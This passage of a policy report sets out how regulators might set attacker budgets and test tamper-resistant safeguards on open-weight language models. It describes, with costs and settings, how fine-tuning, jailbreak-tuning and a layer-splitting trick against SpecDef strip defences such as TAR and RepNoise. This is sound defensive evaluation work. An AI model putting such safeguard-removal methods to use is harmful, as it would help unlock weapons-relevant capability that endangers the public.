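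One way to choose a figure is to assume that attackers get all of the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in training methods, which comes to a factor of about four over three years. Attackers can't use most architectural gains, which lowers the factor, but they can use new post-training methods, which may raise it above four. With a factor of four and the latest hardware trend, a $10,000 attacker at the lowest tier would require a budget of about $130,000, roughly 650 times the $200 attack that Deep Ignorance withstood.

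The margin should multiply $r^T A_k$, so that the caps still limit the result. At the middle tier the product would be $13 million, but this is irrelevant because the substitute costs $200,000. A regulator should also avoid hiding several margins in one figure. Rounding up the attacker's budget, assuming the fastest plausible price fall and then multiplying by four may produce a sum that nobody would defend on its own.

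No margin of this kind covers an entirely new type of attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) formally defines a certificate of tamper resistance relative to a family of attacks, such as fine-tuning with a particular optimiser and step size. A certificate for a larger family has to hold for every attack in it. A safeguard certified against a million dollars of ordinary fine-tuning may therefore still fail against a much cheaper attack, such as abliteration.

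### Review dates

An annual review seems about right for the dollar figures, since chip prices change unevenly and a figure set for five years could be badly out of date by the second. The review should update the reference price of a GPU-hour, the list of substitutes and the estimate of $r$. Epoch AI's 49% is in constant 2025 dollars, and the equivalent in ordinary dollars is 45%, so to treat inflation consistently, a schedule that doesn't adjust its dollar figures for inflation should use the lower rate.

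Some events shouldn't wait for the annual date:

- A researcher publishes an attack outside the family that testers have been using.
- Somebody breaks a released model's safeguard for much less than its approved budget.
- An open-weight model reaches a tier that none had reached before.

The first two should change the tests immediately, even for a model whose developer is about to release it. It would make little sense to approve weights that a published method can unlock for $500 just because the method appeared after the rulebook. Changes to the dollar figures can take effect more slowly. Developers build in some protections months before release, so they could reasonably keep the budget in force when training began.

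An approval should also lapse if the developer waits too long or alters the model. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test affected parts after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A six-month limit would fit the pace at which substitutes and attacks have been appearing, though any limit is a matter of judgement.

### When a released model moves up a tier

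A model's tier can change even if its weights stay the same. Ho cites a rough calculation by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training innovations usually improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Someone could apply such an innovation to weights published a year earlier and raise the model to a tier the original testers thought it couldn't reach. Better tests may also show that the first assessment was wrong.

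A schedule can allow for this beforehand by applying the higher tier's budget to any model close to the threshold. How close counts depends on the harm and on $T$, because a model that must stay below the tier for three years faces more new methods than one that must do so for a year. This is stricter than treating only doubtful cases as the higher tier, and it would hold back some models that never become dangerous. That seems acceptable for tiers that involve mass deaths.

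Tse and colleagues say that if a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. They see hosting platforms as the natural place for access controls, such as checks on who is downloading a model. Those controls also have to cover modified copies, whose uploaders don't reliably keep the original's restrictions. Methods that infer which model a copy descends from could help platforms find such copies, although a determined uploader can defeat these methods.

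The rule should specify who must act and how quickly. A workable rule would require the developer to report the new evidence within days, stop distributing the weights and hold back any update that makes the model more capable. The regulator would warn the organisations responsible for the relevant defences, such as software companies or makers of synthetic DNA. Platforms would take down or restrict the copies they host. These steps don't affect copies that people have already downloaded, so they would mainly slow down people who don't yet have the weights and give defenders notice.

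Developers will be slower to report bad news if a report brings a penalty. It would be better to protect a developer that tested honestly and met the budget in force at the time, and to penalize only concealment and releases made without the tests.

The revised model also becomes a possible substitute at its new tier. The minimum budget $M_k$ limits how far that can lower the requirement for later releases.

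## Testing whether a safeguard meets its budget

A schedule sets a budget and a danger threshold. The tester must attack the model as well as somebody with that much money could, then measure how dangerous it becomes. If the attack fails, either the safeguard was strong or the tester chose poor settings. Most of the procedure below is for telling these two cases apart.

### The procedure

1. Fix the capability measure $D$ and the threshold $\tau_k$ before the first attack, so that nobody can change them after seeing results.
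2. Find a comparison model without the safeguard, and attack it the same way. If an attack doesn't make the comparison model dangerous, its failure on the safeguarded model is uninformative.
3. Tell the testers how the safeguard works, and let them choose the data, the training method and the settings.
4. Have software search over the settings, and repeat promising runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine chance elements, such as the order of the training examples).
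5. Measure $D$ many times during each run, using the best prompts and documents an attacker would have. Plot the highest score so far against everything spent so far, including failed runs.
6. Look at the last doubling of spending. Going from half the budget to all of it should barely move the curve.

Write $\hat D(c)$ for the highest score the testers have reached after spending $c$. The safeguard passes if

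$$\hat D(B_k) < \tau_k \quad\text{and}\quad \hat D(B_k) - \hat D(B_k/2) \approx 0$$

Zloczower and colleagues take the doubling check from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and other security researchers, who argued that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. Strictly, a safeguard meets its budget even if the curve is still rising towards the threshold when the money runs out. But a rising curve means that a slightly more skilful attacker might have crossed the threshold for the same price, so a regulator should make the testers continue until the curve flattens or crosses the threshold.

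A developer that adds the safeguard to a finished model can use the earlier version as the comparison model. If the developer instead filtered the training data, there is no earlier version, and it would have to train a second model on unfiltered data. For a large model, it may have to use a smaller unfiltered model or another developer's unfiltered model.

### Why a fixed list of attacks isn't enough

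The history of TAR shows what can go wrong without such a procedure. During training, TAR simulates 64-step attacks and adjusts the model's weights so that the simulated attacker gains little. In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report trying up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the results with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

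| WMDP subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These averages, though excellent, can overstate TAR's protection because an attacker would use the most effective of the 26 attacks. According to the paper, TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unusual learning rates.

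TAR's developers made stronger claims in 2024, saying that one version resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reran three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code, and found that changing the random seed could be enough to make the defence fail.

They did the same to RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's internal response to harmful material towards random noise. Its makers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. That figure was reproducible, but it came from a single ordering of the data. Qi and colleagues kept the model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of five fine-tuning runs made the model almost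 as harmful as one without the defence.

Results also changed sharply with a different implementation of the training program, slightly different settings, or a different prompt format in the final test. The revised TAR paper claims resistance only to hundreds of steps. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

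### Searching over the settings

The learning rate is probably the first setting to search, since changing it takes an attacker no extra effort. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models with various safeguards at several learning rates and counted the steps until each scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives some of their averages, with "over 510" for models that hadn't passed 60% by the end of the run.

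| Safeguard | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's handling of hazardous text | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | Not given | Not given | Over 510 | 126 |

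A tester who used only the lowest rate would have reported that three of these safeguards withstood the whole attack, but the same three lasted at most 66 steps at the highest rate. At the three higher rates, TAR takes roughly three to seven times as many steps to break as the unprotected model, but that multiplies a cost of only a few cents, so it adds very little protection.

A wider search gives equally bad results for refusals. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack on 21 models, including five with published defences, and used software to choose the settings. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its general ability. Four of the seven defences they applied themselves left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

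The choice of attack made little difference. A kind of "jailbreak-tuning", which builds a jailbreak prompt into the training examples, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. When testing refusals, a tester with limited money should therefore probably tune one or two standard attacks thoroughly before trying unusual ones. This may not apply to safeguards that remove knowledge, because Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attack settings are necessary.

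### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same but ran it for longer. They applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, once at each of three learning rates. Each of these 72 runs on defended models made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

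All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence.

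One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA trains a model to keep its safe behaviour when the weights shift slightly, and concentrates on the examples where that behaviour is weakest. With VAA, Zephyr scored no higher than 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. VAA also greatly reduced the model's general ability. Before the attack, the protected model scored 0.425 on ordinary test questions, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected one.

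The attack it survived was also very cheap. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, three passes would cover 13.5 million tokens and take less than half an hour on one H100, at a cost of under $2. Each run used one random seed and only harmful training data. Under the procedure above, a tester would then try other seeds, higher learning rates and a mixture of harmful and ordinary text, which would also cost little.

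VAA's results on Qwen3 show why the tester should record the attack's best score so far. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost much of its general ability. A tester who checked only the final model would underestimate the attack, because a real attacker can save a copy at the peak.

### How far Deep Ignorance is from a 1% rule

The filtered Deep Ignorance models have the best published claim to durability, but the fine-tuning they withstood used only about 0.055% as many tokens as their pre-training. A 1% rule would require them to withstand fine-tuning on 5.5 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as they have withstood so far. For a model of this size, that fine-tuning would take about 160 H100-hours, or $480 at $3 an hour, so a university group could easily test whether filtering survives a 1% attack on a small model.

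The strongly filtered model's makers reported that it withstood 10,000 steps, but a test by Rosati and colleagues makes that claim less certain. At the highest learning rate, the model passed 60% after about 126 steps, though it still lasted longer than TAR. At the next rate down, it hadn't reached 60% by step 510.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The unprotected Llama model started at 48% and passed 60% in ten steps, which is too few to learn much biology. It was more likely learning how to answer this kind of question. The filtered model started at 41%, and some of its improvement may have had the same cause. An independent test with open-ended questions and a thorough search over learning rates would help settle this. Until someone has run one, a regulator shouldn't accept that filtering withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

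### A safeguard that passes ordinary tests and still fails

SpecDef is a warning to testers that a safeguard can withstand ordinary fine-tuning and still be breakable. Rosati and colleagues designed this defence, which rescales a model's weights, and then proved that it could be broken. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. SpecDef multiplies the strongest effects of a few layers' matrices by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds layers that compensate so that the model's answers stay the same.

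Fine-tuning fails because the model is now extremely sensitive to small changes in those weights. Steps of normal size overshoot and ruin the model, while steps small enough to avoid this teach it nothing. When the multiplier was large enough, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed at every learning rate the researchers tried. Three less common training algorithms also failed.

The way around it is to split the multiplication into stages. Suppose the defender used a multiplier of one million. An attacker can replace the affected layer with three layers in a row that each multiply by 100, because $100 \times 100 \times 100$ is one million. The model's answers stay the same again, but no single layer is sensitive enough to ruin the training. In general, if the largest multiplier is $M$ and the network has $n$ layers, the theorem states that adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers reduces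 it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

The compute an attacker needs grows in proportion to $k$, but the defender has to square $M$ to double $k$. Raising the multiplier from a million to a trillion, for example, only raises the number of layers the attacker needs from three to six. In the researchers' experiment with one protected layer, one added layer undid a multiplier of 100,000, and three undid a multiplier of one billion. When they protected every layer of a small model with a multiplier of ten million, the attack required a model about ten times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

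The proof covers defences that slow training by reshaping the weight matrices, under some technical assumptions. It doesn't show how well data filtering works. It also exposes a weakness in the doubling check. A tester could spend $1,000 or $1 million on ordinary fine-tuning of a SpecDef model and see the same flat line, while someone else could defeat the safeguard in an afternoon by rearranging the model's layers. Testers therefore need to know how the safeguard works, and part of the budget should pay for experts to design attacks suited to it.

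### When the score doesn't measure danger

Testers can't have a biologist assess thousands of models, so they use automatic scores. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge and are designed to avoid asking directly for anything hazardous. A model can answer these correctly and still be unable to help with a weapon. StrongREJECT gives credit for a convincing answer, but a convincing protocol for growing a virus may be wrong.

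Automatic scores also agree only moderately with one another. In the attacks by Hossain and colleagues, increases in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in three other safety scores. A sensible compromise is to use an automatic score to guide the search, then have experts examine the few most dangerous models it finds. The final decision should depend on the experts' assessment, because the tier's threshold concerns help with causing real harm.

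An attack may damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but loses much of its knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 18%. Counting that as a successful attack would make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

The defence itself can also damage the model, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. The published TAR model scored about 18% on the same test before anyone attacked it, while the original Llama scored about 45%. A model that can't answer ordinary questions will also do badly on dangerous ones, and few people would want to use it.

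One answer is to combine the scores for safety and general ability. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured eleven models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. They multiplied each model's error rate on WMDP's biology questions by its average score on general tests, then averaged the product over the attack. TAR ranked last because its general ability was very low, even though its safety score was high.

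This is useful for comparing research methods but unsuitable for deciding whether a model has met a budget. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses can get a good average, even though an attacker with enough money for 500 steps can break it. The highest score went to Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its synthetic training data may explain this.

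A limit on how much ability a model can lose, such as the 10% that Hossain and colleagues used, works better but can exclude models that are still dangerous. A terrorist wouldn't care if fine-tuning made the model 15% worse at history and mathematics. Experts who measure usable help with the harm don't need a separate limit, because a model too damaged to help will score badly. Testers should also try to repair the damage by mixing ordinary text into the harmful data, as a competent attacker would.

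### What it costs to test a large budget

Testing directly whether a safeguard withstands a $1 million attack costs about $1 million. That pays for one campaign, including failed runs and the search over settings. Another team with the same money might choose different data or have a better idea.

Suppose each independent campaign has the same chance $q$ of breaking the safeguard. If $m$ campaigns all fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that

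$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

| Campaigns that all failed | Chance of success they can't rule out | Cost at a $10,000 budget | Cost at a $1 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $10,000 | $1 million |
| 3 | 63% | $30,000 | $3 million |
| 10 | 26% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 29 | 10% | $290,000 | $29 million |

Even a 10% chance of success per attacker isn't very reassuring if many groups try. With ten independent attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, and one is enough if that attacker publishes the result. Real test campaigns aren't independent, because testers read the same papers and tend to miss the same things, so the table probably overstates how much repeated failed attacks prove.

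Any company that trains large models can afford 29 campaigns at $10,000 each. At $1 million each, they would cost about five times as much as DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3. The $50 million budget in the top row of the illustrative schedule can't be tested this way, because a single campaign would cost as much as training an equivalent model.

Testing in stages avoids wasting money on weak safeguards. The testers could spend $1,000 first, then $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and stop as soon as an attack works. Going through every stage costs about $1.11 million, 11% more than the last stage alone. Based on the published evidence, most existing safeguards would fail at the $1,000 stage.

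Extrapolation is a cheaper way to test the last stages. In an invented example, the best score is 20 points below the threshold at $10,000 and rises by three points for each tenfold increase in spending, so if the trend held, it would still be 14 points below at $1 million. But the trend may come from only one kind of attack. In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, TAR's score at the lowest learning rate rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps, and extrapolating from that would have predicted that the safeguard would hold. At five times that learning rate, the score passed 60% in about 126 steps.

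A regulator who accepts extrapolation should therefore apply it only to the best result across all attacks, and require a wide gap below the threshold. A developer could also make up for testers' smaller budgets by giving them the documents it filtered out, the unprotected version of the model and the code for the defence. If testers with this help can't break the safeguard for $100,000, an outsider with $1 million might well fail too, although nobody knows how much the help is worth in dollars.

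The developer could also offer a prize to vetted teams that break the safeguard for less than its budget. It would pay only for a success, and many teams would try different ideas. However, the prize has to be large enough to justify the teams' own spending, which is difficult when the budget is $1 million, and the winners would hold a dangerous model that somebody has to secure.

For budgets up to perhaps $100,000, it seems reasonable to require several full campaigns. At $1 million, developers may realistically be able to provide only one or two, plus cheaper, well-informed testing. The regulator should treat the result as weaker evidence and be more willing to refuse the release if the harm is severe.

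### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Developers could also save money by building the same safeguard into a series of small models, fine-tuning each until the safeguard fails completely, and extrapolating to estimate how much fine-tuning it would withstand in the full-size model. This would work only if resistance changed predictably with model size, and there is little evidence that it does.

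Model size seems to give refusals little protection. Using the same kind of LoRA attack on each model, Hossain and colleagues reached StrongREJECT scores of 0.86 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.93 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8-billion versions. A second attack on the two Qwen models gave 0.88 and 0.89. The larger models had only ordinary safety training, so the results don't show how a purpose-built defence would scale.

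Dahlgren and Muhamed found no correlation between model size and their measure. Among three Qwen models, the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 0.277, the 1.7-billion version 0.334, and the 4-billion version 0.284. Each test had only 100 questions and no model had more than 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

For safeguards that leave knowledge out of the model, the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi allow a rough projection. Undoing their filtering method took 2.09 million tokens on a model with about a billion parameters. Among their small models, that number seems to grow at a rate somewhere between the square root of model size and direct proportion to it. If that holds for larger models, one with a trillion active parameters would need between 65 million and 2 billion tokens, which would cost about $800 to $26,000 in training computation alone.

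A thirtyfold range is too wide to prove that a safeguard meets a $10,000 budget. But both ends are far below $1 million, so the projection is enough to reject a claim that this safeguard would meet a $1 million budget. Small models are therefore more useful for ruling safeguards out than for approving them, and the developer should still have to test the model it plans to release.

### Who should test, and what they should certify

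Casper and colleagues found a gap between makers' claims and outside tests, which is a strong reason not to rely on developers alone. A developer's engineers know the model best, but they want it to pass, and they have often spent months thinking about the same few attacks. The developer could pay for the test while the regulator chooses the team, so that testers don't lose business by breaking the safeguard. The team should keep every training log, including those from failed runs, because the regulator can't otherwise tell a thorough search from a brief one.

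The certificate should describe a limited test in exact terms. Qi and colleagues compare this with burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means only that the safe withstood an expert with a set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model's certificate might state that three outside teams each spent $100,000 attacking it in October 2026, and list the GPU-hours, training tokens and expert hours they used and the kinds of attack they tried. It should also give the highest score they reached and how much the last doubling of spending added to it.

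Anyone who later finds a cheaper attack could then see whether the testers had tried it. If they hadn't, the regulator would know which other models were certified without being tested against that attack and could order new tests for any not yet released.
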